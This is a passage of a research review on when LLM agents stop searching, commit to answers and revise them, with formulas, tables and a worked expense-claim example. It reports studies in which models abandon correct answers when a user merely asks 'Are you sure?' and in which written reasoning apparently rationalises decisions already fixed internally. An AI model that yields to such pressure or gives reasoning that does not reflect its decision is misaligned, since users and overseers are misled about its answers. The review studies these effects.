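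A separate language model sorted the wrong decisions into eight categories. On the harder test, 58.7% were superficial associations, in which the agent inferred a match from keywords, file names or a general resemblance. In another 29.8%, the agent misunderstood the vulnerability. On an easier test with randomly chosen changes, the shares were 55.9% and 22.9%. Such mistakes can arise in a case like the PHP library Pomm, where one data converter let attackers insert database commands. Another change in the same project also alters how the library handles text with backslashes, but in a different converter, and it leaves the flaw in place.

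Storhaug and colleagues conclude that stopping too soon is not the main cause of these errors, but they also write that agents often make the errors worse by committing confidently without looking for contrary evidence. The two statements are compatible because their category for giving up prematurely covers only agents that stop after running into difficulty. An agent that accepts a change as soon as it finds a matching keyword falls under superficial association, even if it never opened the code that would have refuted the match. Under AlphaDiana's test, that run could count as premature commitment. The category shares don't show how many such runs there were, and the model that assigned the categories was told which tools the agent had called but not what they returned.

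*Favia* also describes cases where skipping a document was reasonable. In 24% of successful runs with Llama 3.3 70B on the harder test, the agent never opened the vulnerability report. Many of these runs involved changes that only edited documentation or were plainly irrelevant, so the report could not have altered the decision.

Sometimes only the user has the missing fact. Suppose the expense agent asks about the claimant and is told that she "works with us". If it takes her for an employee, it has settled on a partial match, and the mistake stands unless the user corrects it. Tests of agents usually rely on simulated users who are more helpful than this one. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, repeatedly rewrote a simulated user's persona to find behaviour that made a given agent fail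 while the task remained solvable. GPT-5.4's scores fell in all 12 settings they tried, by a median of 16.1 points, and in the telecoms setting from 81.5% to 56.2%. Errors by the simulated user spoiled the task in fewer than 2.5% of the failed conversations. The drops include failures of every kind, so they do not show how often the agent answered too early, but they suggest that tests with cooperative users miss many failures.

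### Searching after the evidence has run out

Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep looking when looking no longer helps. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents HotpotQA questions, a search tool and eight actions, then made the tool return paragraphs from unrelated questions instead of real results. The tool sometimes failed throughout, sometimes recovered after one to three results, and sometimes failed only later, so neither stopping at once nor continuing to the end was always right.

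After each result, the researchers asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time, yet most of them kept searching. On 284 questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but it then answered only one of those questions on its own. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

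An agent that stops late might seem to be responding to bad results when it is only running out of steps, because a long run of failures also takes time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

Δ is positive for an agent that stops because useless results have piled up, zero for one that decides when to stop from the step count alone, and negative for one that answers mainly after finding something useful. The four open models had Δ values between −0.11 and −0.02 when unaided.

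The researchers then tried several remedies. One was a stopping rule that required the agent to answer after five consecutive results judged useless. They first stated the rule in the prompt and then enforced it in the harness, which removed every action except answering after the fifth useless result. The table shows average success across all kinds of tool failure and runs with a working tool.

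| Remedy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Permission and the stopping rule in words | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Permission and a count of remaining actions | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Enforced stopping rule | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |

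Enforcing a stop after useless results raised every model's success, and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 50.1% to 59.8%. It also raised Δ to between 0.33 and 0.37, which was almost inevitable under such a rule. A count of the remaining actions worked about as well for most models and better for Qwen2.5 7B, but the three smaller models mostly used it to answer on the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and gained nothing from the extra searches, while the stopping point under the enforced rule did not change.

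Allowing Qwen3 8B to answer from memory made it stop sooner, but this remedy for stopping too late can also make a model answer too early. On questions where the tool recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

Forcing an answer helped here partly because a model may remember facts from Wikipedia, but it cannot know a company's expense policy that it has never seen. In rule-based classification, a stopping rule should therefore make the agent ask the user or hand the case to a person when a missing rule or fact could change the label.

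### Orders to check more, and checklists

An instruction to check more applies to every case, including those the agent has already checked enough, and sets no stopping point. The agent will still skip the decisive check if it follows the instruction loosely, and can run out of steps if it follows it too eagerly.

Roh and Han saw both problems. When they tried a stricter prompt that forbade the agent to answer before opening a passage, the share of MuSiQue runs without reading fell only from 65.5% to 48.1%. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on MuSiQue, did not change on HotpotQA and fell by 2.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The enforced gate worked better than the prompt, but only for agents that often skipped reading. GPT-5 mini at medium effort already read reliably. In a smaller test with 100 questions per dataset, the gate left its accuracy unchanged on HotpotQA and lowered it by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA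 and 4 on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of runs that reached the step limit rose from 15% to 35%, and all eight questions that changed from right to wrong ended at that limit.

A checklist names the conditions that could change the label, so the agent can use it to see what to check and when it has finished. The entries for the expense policy would be whether there is a receipt, the amount, and whether the claimant is a contractor. Because the first rule that applies decides the case, the agent can stop once it has found that rule, confirmed that no exception blocks it, and excluded every rule above it. It needs all three entries for the 18-euro taxi ride, but only the first two for an 80-euro ride without a receipt. If it cannot find a value, it records that and asks, instead of guessing or searching endlessly.

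A checklist fixed in advance also makes failures easier to prove. Under AlphaDiana's codebook, an item on such a list counts as evidence that the check was necessary, so a reviewer does not have to argue afterwards that the agent should have made it.

None of these studies compares a full checklist with a general instruction to check more on a task with written rules. Roig's database tasks come closest, since the instruction that worked so well there named one particular step. Yang and colleagues' customs agents gained little or nothing from six decision rules in their instructions, but they didn't have to record a finding for each rule. Models also followed Zhang and colleagues' stopping rule only partly when it was given only in the prompt. Both results favour a harness that rejects a final label until every required entry is filled in.

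The entries have to match the conditions in the rules. Roh and Han tried stricter gates that also rejected an answer when the opened passages mentioned too few of the names in the question. In tests on 100 questions, these gates intervened more than twice per question on average but changed accuracy by at most three points. Matching names and counting opened documents are both crude substitutes for checking a condition. Without a gate, the agent had already opened at least one passage in 43% of the discipline failures. An agent can also fill in an entry wrongly, so each entry should give the recorded value and its location in the case file, where a person or a program can check it.

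## Settling on an answer before the reasoning ends

A trace shows which rules an agent opened but not when it settled on a label. An expense agent may settle on "reject" in its first sentence and still go on to read every rule. The commitment point is the point in a run after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. Researchers look for it by cutting the written reasoning short and asking for an answer, or by reading an answer from the model's internal activity.

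### Cutting the reasoning at successive points

To measure when a model settles on an answer, a researcher cuts the written reasoning from a finished run short at several points. At each cut, the researcher adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and records the probability the model gives each allowed label of coming next. The researcher then finds the earliest cut where the run's final label is the most probable and remains so at every later cut.

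Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, make five cuts, after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning. They convert the raw score s(o) of each option o into a probability:

P(o) = exp s(o) / Σ exp s(o′), summed over all options o′.

Suppose the expense agent is working on the contractor's 18-euro taxi ride without a receipt, and the five cuts give these invented probabilities.

| Reasoning kept | Latest point covered | Approve | Reject | Refer |
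|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 25% | The receipt is missing | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 50% | The 20-euro exception applies | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 75% | The claimant is a contractor | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 100% | No other rule applies | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

"Refer" takes the lead at 75% and keeps it, so the commitment point is 75%. The switch happened somewhere between 50% and 75%, and only finer cuts would locate it. The calculation doesn't use the gold label. If the agent had overlooked the exception, "reject" might have led at all five cuts. The commitment point would then be 0%, and the answer would be wrong.

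### The finite-answer theory

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. Their theory covers tasks with a fixed list of answers. If ξ is the model's state after some stretch of text, the score of a continuation y is the log of its probability:

S(y | ξ) = Σ log p(yₜ | ξ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of y.

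Because an answer may have several wordings, its score S(a | ξ) is the log of their summed probabilities. With two answers, a single number then describes the model's preference:

δ = S(yes | ξ) − S(no | ξ).

A positive δ favours "yes", whose probability is 1 / (1 + e^−δ). Let a* be the answer the model finally gives, T the token at which that answer becomes visible, and aₛ the answer it prefers at token s. The commitment time is

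t* = the smallest t < T such that |δₜ| ≥ γ and aₛ = a* for every s from t up to T.

The margin γ excludes near-ties. Zhang and colleagues set it to 2, which requires the preferred answer to have a probability of at least 0.88. The lead, T − t*, is the number of tokens between commitment and the visible answer.

They leave tests with more than two labels to future work, and note that such tests could require a lasting top label, a margin over the runner-up or low overall uncertainty. The choice would matter for the taxi claim, because requiring a log-ratio margin of 2 would move the commitment point from 75% to 100%. The log of the ratio between "refer" and "approve" is ln(0.75/0.20), or about 1.3, at 75% and about 3.5 at 100%.

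Zhang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 352 arithmetic problems with yes-or-no answers, such as whether four numbers have an even sum. The model wrote its working in a fixed five-line format. Its preference for yes or no settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, in responses of about 37 to 54 tokens. In a rerun with stricter formatting, the gap was 3.5 to 14 tokens. In the main template, the fourth line contains "even" or "odd", so part of the gap is the distance from that line to the "yes" or "no" in the fifth.

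The model's early preference was sometimes wrong. On problems that compared two sums, it got 10 of 64 wrong, and in eight of those it had committed to the wrong answer before writing it.

The definition also requires the complete run, because nobody can tell when a preference appears whether it will last. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped as soon as δ reached the margin and had favoured the same answer for three tokens. On the even-or-odd problems, the answer at that point matched the final one 51 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Rules tuned on other runs of the same template matched in 90 to 100% of new runs.

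### A sharp transition, and what follows it

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) truncated models' reasoning after each sentence. They tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence most, which is not necessarily where its top answer last changes.

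Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on one mathematics set, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after only 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. After that boundary, confidence never fell back below halfway between its level without reasoning and its final level.

The choice of traces contributed to this result. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model was right without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore had to rise by at least 0.5 over each remaining trace, though not necessarily in one sentence.

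To check whether the later sentences mattered, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and asked for the answer again.

| Numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. This is a little too strong, since changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. The comparison also favours their view, because the model could still read the intact early reasoning when only the later numbers were wrong. Still, the later sentences clearly mattered much less than the early ones. A reader could not tell this from the wording, because sentences opened with "wait" or "but" about as often after the boundary as before it.

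Scalena and colleagues then used the boundary to save computation. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) whether the model's current answer is final. When the probe predicted twice in a row that it was, they stopped the reasoning and prompted the model for its answer. This shortened the median trace by up to 55%, depending on the model and test, and they describe the effect on performance as negligible.

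The largest saving did not always come with the smallest loss of accuracy. On the logic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. These puzzles have many interlocking conditions, so they resemble rule-based classification more than the other tests do.

### What a forced answer measures

A forced answer is the one the model gives when its reasoning is cut off, and the model may have formed it only because it was asked. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a check for this, asking for the answer at the same cut with two different phrases. If the model had already settled on an answer, right or wrong, it should give the same one both times. In the first tenth of a trace, the two phrases produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Very early commitment points therefore need to be checked with a second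 phrase before anyone relies on them.

The kind of task matters too. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B at three stages of its training, interrupting it while it added four- and six-digit numbers. The model could often give the right sum at the start, failed when interrupted during the working, and recovered near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of traces in any group had reached a correct answer that then stayed correct. When interrupted, the model may just be giving a partial result, such as the digit in the current column. Dalton also counts only correct answers as commitments, which excludes traces that settle early on a wrong sum.

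*Settle* (2026) applies a similar criterion to competition mathematics and finds a very different result. Between 84 and 88% of traces from three small models reached a lasting correct answer early, typically 19 to 32% of the way through. Models evidently don't settle on an answer after a standard fraction of their reasoning.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) instead defines the preference at each cut by averaging over all the ways the reasoning could continue. A researcher could estimate this by letting the expense agent finish 20 times from the 25% cut and counting the labels. If 18 runs ended in "refer", the original run was already likely to end in "refer" at that cut, even though a forced answer there would be "reject". This method avoids forcing an answer from unfinished reasoning, but it needs many runs for each cut.

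### Early and right, early and wrong

A model that commits early to a correct answer could stop reasoning there. *Settle* estimates how many tokens this could save by using the answer key to stop each trace at its first lasting correct answer. For Qwen3-4B, this would cut the average trace from 4,809 tokens to 2,065 and raise accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4%. These figures are a best case, because no real system has the answer key.

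Pan and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about pictures and analyzed only the ones it got wrong. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option already led at the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead. On average, the correct option led slightly before any reasoning, at 0.285 to 0.268. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead from then on.

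These margins are tiny, and the other two-thirds of errors became fixed after the midpoint. Pan and colleagues do not report how often correct answers became fixed equally early. If a third of correct answers did, early commitment would not distinguish errors from successes.

Their more useful finding is that the evidence for the right answer was often still available. They replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how much each option's probability changed. By the end of the reasoning, the original picture added 0.074 to the probability of the correct option and only 0.015 to that of the wrong one, but the model still chose the wrong one.

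Pan and colleagues then kept the reasoning unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention (the weight it gives each part of its input) from the text its answer relied on to relevant parts of the picture. Across five tests, this corrected 7 to 18% of wrong answers and made 1 to 3% of right answers wrong. Asking for the answer again without this shift raised scores by 0.4 points on average.

A model that seems to have settled on a wrong answer would often correct itself if it kept reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examines rules that end the reasoning once the model is confident or keeps repeating an answer. When these rules stopped on a wrong answer, further reasoning would have corrected it in 42.4% of cases for the confidence rule and 54.8% for the repetition rule. In the remaining cases, the full reasoning also ended in a wrong answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is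 Evidence* (2026) calls this pattern initial-answer persistence, in which a model that answers wrongly without reasoning often reaches the same answer after reasoning.

An early preference is harmful only if it is wrong and later evidence doesn't change it. Suppose two expense agents favour "refer" as soon as they see the word "contractor", then check the receipt and the amount. They find an 80-euro fare without a receipt, which should be rejected. The early preference does no harm if the first agent switches to "reject", but it causes an error if the second still answers "refer".

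A commitment point alone cannot distinguish these two agents, because both favour "refer" throughout on the 18-euro claim. A tester has to change a fact that the agent reads after that point and see whether the label changes to match. The experiments with altered numbers were similar, but they corrupted the model's own reasoning instead of giving it new evidence.

### Reading an answer from a model's activations

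In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final choice of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial reasoning, without interrupting the model. On general-knowledge questions, the probes were accurate almost from the start, well before a second model could predict the answer from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model both began near chance and improved together. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%.

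*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes can predict small models' answers before the models write any reasoning. It measures the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. Applying ordered rules with exceptions is closer to deduction than to recall, which suggests that an agent's written steps may matter more when it applies such rules than when it recalls facts.

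A probe that predicts a model's answer from its activations may only be picking up clues in the question. *Why2Speak* (2026) controls for this in a task where a model decides whether to intervene, by comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the text. When the model decided without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 and the baseline 0.621, so the activations contained the decision. When the model reasoned first, a probe applied before the reasoning did little better than the baseline.

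A decision that a probe can read may not drive the answer. Researchers test this by steering the model, which means pushing its activations towards the other answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) reversed 7 to 79% of decisions about whether to call a tool, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. In the finite-answer experiments, steering moved δ slightly but changed none of the final answers. Dalton could read the carried digits of a sum from the activations but could not reliably control them.

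#### The car-wash question

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on one question. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times, and letting it reason at length barely helped.

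To see whether the answer was already present internally, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the answer word, the oracle output "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated texts. It did so in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving, which might mean that those runs started with the wrong answer and changed it late.

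The evidence is preliminary, as Jo says. It covers 16 runs that ended in "walk" and six that ended in "drive", at a single layer of the network. The 68% was measured just before the answer word, which can follow a good deal of reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle output "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs, and the later increase was not statistically significant.

The oracle was also sensitive to wording. When Jo tested it on activations that included the answer itself, it identified "walk" in 2 of 16 runs when asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when asked to choose between walking and driving. These results support the idea that a wrong answer can be present before the model writes it, but they cannot show that the model had decided before it began to reason.

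### From closed questions to agents

The four main studies used open models with 4 to 26 billion parameters for these measurements, because probes require access to activations and the scoring requires exact probabilities. The strongest commercial models rarely provide either. The tasks were arithmetic, mathematics, science, logic, pictures and the car-wash question, and in each the model had all the information it needed at the start. Scalena and colleagues warn that a commitment boundary may take a different form, or may not exist, in agents that use tools.

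An agent's early preference for a label can be a reasonable guess about evidence it has not yet read. When a tool returns a new fact, the preferred label should sometimes change, and the timing of that change depends on when the fact arrived as well as on how the model reasons. An agent that stops before reading the evidence can also appear committed to its early preference simply because it has seen nothing that would change it.

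Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to measure settling in agents that search for evidence. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and compared its activations across runs at the same step. The more alike the activations were at the fourth step, the less the runs later varied in length (correlation −0.35). But the similarity of the retrieved text was a better predictor (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the activations added no significant predictive power. Runs that were consistently wrong looked about as settled as runs that were right.

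Instructing agents to commit to a strategy reduced the variation between repeated runs by 28% compared with a neutral instruction of the same length, but did not improve accuracy. Agreement between runs therefore cannot show whether an agent committed too soon or was right to commit.

A test for rule-based agents would need to interrupt the agent just before and just after it sees the evidence. In the taxi case, the tester would score the three labels just before and just after the agent opens the claimant's record, then rerun the second half with "employee" in place of "contractor", which changes the correct label from "refer" to "approve". An agent that favoured "refer" before opening the record and still answers "refer" after the change has committed too early, regardless of what it writes about the record in its reasoning.

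## When a second look lowers accuracy

A developer who worries that an agent decides too early can ask it to check its answer. The agent may then correct a wrong label or change a right one. Whether accuracy rises depends on how often it does each and on its initial accuracy.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A revision can have four outcomes. For the contractor's 18-euro taxi claim, where the correct label is "refer", they could look like this.

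| First label | Label after revision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | Refer | Right stays right |
| Refer | Approve | Right becomes wrong |
| Reject | Refer | Wrong becomes right |
| Reject | Approve | Wrong stays wrong |

In the last row, the agent changes its label but is still wrong, so counting changed labels can overstate the number of corrections.

Two rates are enough to summarise these outcomes, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, showed (a different team from the one behind the customs test). The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer survives the revision. The critique score, CS, is the chance that the revision fixes a wrong one. "Confidence" here has nothing to do with how sure the model sounds. If A is the accuracy before revision, the accuracy afterwards is

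A·CL + (1 − A)·CS.

The first term covers the right answers that the model keeps, and the second covers the wrong answers that it fixes. Together they include every answer that ends up right, so the formula is exact for any set of cases on which both rates were measured.

For tasks with a fixed list of labels, Yang and colleagues estimate the rates by presenting each label to the model as its own previous answer and recording the probability that it then chooses the correct label. CL is this probability when the previous answer was correct. CS is the average of this probability over the wrong labels, each weighted by how likely the model was to choose it. For open-ended tasks, they run the answer and the revision several times and estimate the rates from the counts.

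### The break-even accuracy

Revision fixes a share (1 − A)·CS of all cases and breaks a share A·(1 − CL). It raises accuracy when it fixes more than it breaks:

(1 − A)·CS > A·(1 − CL).

Dividing both sides by (1 − A)(1 − CL) gives the form in which Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, state the condition:

CS / (1 − CL) > A / (1 − A).

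The left side is the repair rate divided by the damage rate. The right side is the odds that the first answer was right, which are 1.5 at 60% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Solving for A gives the accuracy below which revision helps:

A < CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Suppose an agent keeps 95% of its right answers (CL = 0.95) and fixes 30% of its wrong ones (CS = 0.30). Its break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857. The table shows results for two agents with these rates on 1,000 cases.

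| | Agent at 60% | Agent at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 600 | 900 |
| Right answers broken | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 120 | 30 |
| Right after revision | 690 | 885 |

With the same revision habits, one agent gains nine points of accuracy and the other loses one and a half, because the more accurate agent has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. An agent that started at 95% and broke right answers at the same rate would have to fix 95% of its errors to keep its accuracy unchanged. Reitich notes that if it broke more than one in 19 of its right answers, even fixing every error would not make up for the loss.

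Real models show the same pattern. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a second time, it fixed 49.6% of its errors, more than any of the other ten models they tested. Its accuracy still fell from 84.3% to 82.3%, because it also changed 11.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Qwen2.5 72B fixed only 13.5% of its errors but kept 98.2% of its right answers, so its accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.4%.

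### Repeated rounds, and whether the rates hold

In a follow-up paper, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, asked what happens when the model revises again and again. If both rates stay the same in every round, each round multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and the break-even accuracy by CL − CS. Writing L for CS / (1 − CL + CS), the accuracy after t rounds is

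Aₜ = L + (CL − CS)ᵗ · (A₀ − L).

In the example, CL − CS is 0.65. After five rounds, the agent that began at 0.90 has fallen to about 0.862 and the one that began at 0.60 has risen to about 0.827. Both keep moving towards 0.857 without ever crossing it. So if the first round lowers an agent's accuracy, further rounds will lower it more, provided the rates are constant.

Yang and colleagues argue that these rates should stay constant across rounds, since the model sees only its latest answer and cannot tell which round it is in. That argument is reasonable for a single question but weaker for a whole test, because the easy errors are fixed first. Suppose an agent has 100 wrong labels. It has a 60% chance of fixing each of 50 labels in any round, and it never fixes the other 50. It fixes 30 in the first round, so CS, the share of wrong labels fixed in a round, is 0.30. Of the 70 that remain,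 only 20 are fixable, and the agent will fix about 12 of those in the second round. CS drops to 0.17, although the agent's chance of fixing any given label has not changed.

Their data fit the assumption better than this example suggests. They calculated the rates from one round and compared the predicted curve with five measured rounds for some pairings of eight models and eight tests, and the curves were close. Llama 3 8B also reached the same accuracy whether it started with all its answers right or all wrong. But they plot the two rates round by round only for Llama 3 8B, where both are nearly flat, and the open models in the study are all small.

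In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models up to three rounds to fix their wrong answers to school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's chat model fixed six of its 30 errors in the first round and none after that. At a steady 20% per round, it would have fixed about 15. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku kept improving and reached 68% and 61%, close to what constant rates would give. DeepSeek may have stalled because Li set the models to always choose their most probable wording, which makes a model likely to repeat a failed revision. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, sampled the wording at random.

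*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a steeper change in a loop where eight models judged their own answers and revised the ones they rejected. The share of right answers that the models left alone collapsed over successive rounds. Selection must explain part of this, because answers the model accepts leave the loop. A right answer still there in a later round is one that the model has already rejected once or has only just produced. Even so, anyone who builds such a loop will have to deal with these answers, and the first round's CL will overstate how often the model leaves them alone.

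Chaining two different operations raises a similar problem, because the formula treats all right answers alike, however the agent reached them. Reitich had Mistral solve problems with the help of another model's solution, then had a third model check the result. In most groups of problems, the final outcome could be predicted well from whether the intermediate answer was right, but in one group a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points. The limit L is therefore a rough guide to where repeated revision leads, while the one-round formula doesn't depend on this assumption.

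### The first experiments, in 2023

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. The experimenters kept the model's answer if it was right and asked the model to try again if it was wrong. This procedure sets CL to 1, so accuracy cannot fall.

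Huang and colleagues removed this help. They asked each model to answer, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

| Model and procedure | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5, two rounds without help | 74.7% | 41.8% |
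| GPT-3.5, stopping at the correct answer | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4, two rounds without help | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, stopping at the correct answer | 97.5% | 85.5% |

They tried several wordings of the review request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 as well, and every one of them lowered accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons in the earlier work. In one constrained writing task, the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt had, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A company could make the same mistake if only its review prompt mentioned the 20-euro exception, because the gain would come from adding the missing rule, not from the second look. The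 other comparison did not account for the number of responses used. A debate among three copies of a model used nine responses and reached 83.0% on GSM8K, but taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

A month later, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, which is closer to rule-based classification because every task has fixed labels. A simulated user gave the model a case, received a label, and replied with a challenge such as "Are you sure?", after which the model could confirm or change its label. Across ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

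Every model changed its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, so the models had some ability to detect their errors, but not enough to prevent a loss of accuracy. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about three to one. But it began at 88% accuracy, where right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than seven to one, so it changed more right answers than wrong ones and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

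The largest loss, 30.1 points, came on a legal task with yes-or-no answers. The models changed 49% of their right answers, so CL is about 0.51. They also changed 59% of their wrong answers, and with only two labels, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so CS is about 0.59. A model with these average rates would drift towards 54% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss, if the user kept asking.

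FlipFlop measures something slightly different from a neutral second look, because some of its challenges express an opinion. Neither "I don't think so, are you sure?" nor "Are you absolutely certain about that?" gives the model a new fact about the case, but the first lowered accuracy by 23 points and the second by seven.

### Newer models and a more mixed picture

By 2025 the average result had turned positive, but results varied widely. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares self-correction methods on seven tests of about 100 questions each. Averaged over several models, the four methods that use no outside tools changed GSM8K accuracy by between −18.8 and +5.8 points. The largest gain, 22.1 points, was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

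The best method's gain on GSM8K may have come mostly from prompting the models to reason, which the plain prompt did not do. Telling them to reason step by step in their first answer added 5.5 points without any revision. The gain on GPQA started from 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the test's usual four options, so something other than poor reasoning, perhaps the answer format, probably lowered the first scores. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most tests. They attribute this to the checking already built into its first answer.

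In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on logic puzzles, reasoning tests and word games. A second look raised accuracy in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and test, though many of the gains were too small to be statistically significant. The clearest improvement was on SAT puzzles, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Mistral Large's accuracy on these rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all cases from right to wrong. On the two reasoning and knowledge tests, that share was as high as 13.25%.

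SAT puzzles suit revision because solutions are hard to find but easy to check by going through the clauses. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers to 23 other reasoning tasks, and the tasks with higher ratings tended to gain more from revision (correlation 0.65). Rule-based classification falls somewhere in between. An agent can check at a glance whether a claim exceeds 500 euros, but to check that "refer" is right it has to go through the rules again, with the same chance of misreading an exception. The most similar task in their set, a board-game test of reasoning with contradictory information, gained 5.9 points on average.

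*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the largest set of measurements, covering 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. It lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The procedures differed between models, so these counts give only a rough ranking of the tests. Still, revision did harm most often on BoolQ, the test most like rule-based classification because it involves applying a written text to a question.

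#### Do stronger models correct themselves less?

The break-even condition makes revision riskier for a more accurate model, and Li proposes that such a model is also worse at fixing its errors. DeepSeek, at 94% accuracy, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%) in a single attempt. GPT-3.5, at 66%, fixed 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku, at 70%, fixed 43 of 148 (29%). Li suggests that weaker models make shallow arithmetic errors, which they catch on a second look, while stronger models misread the problem both times.

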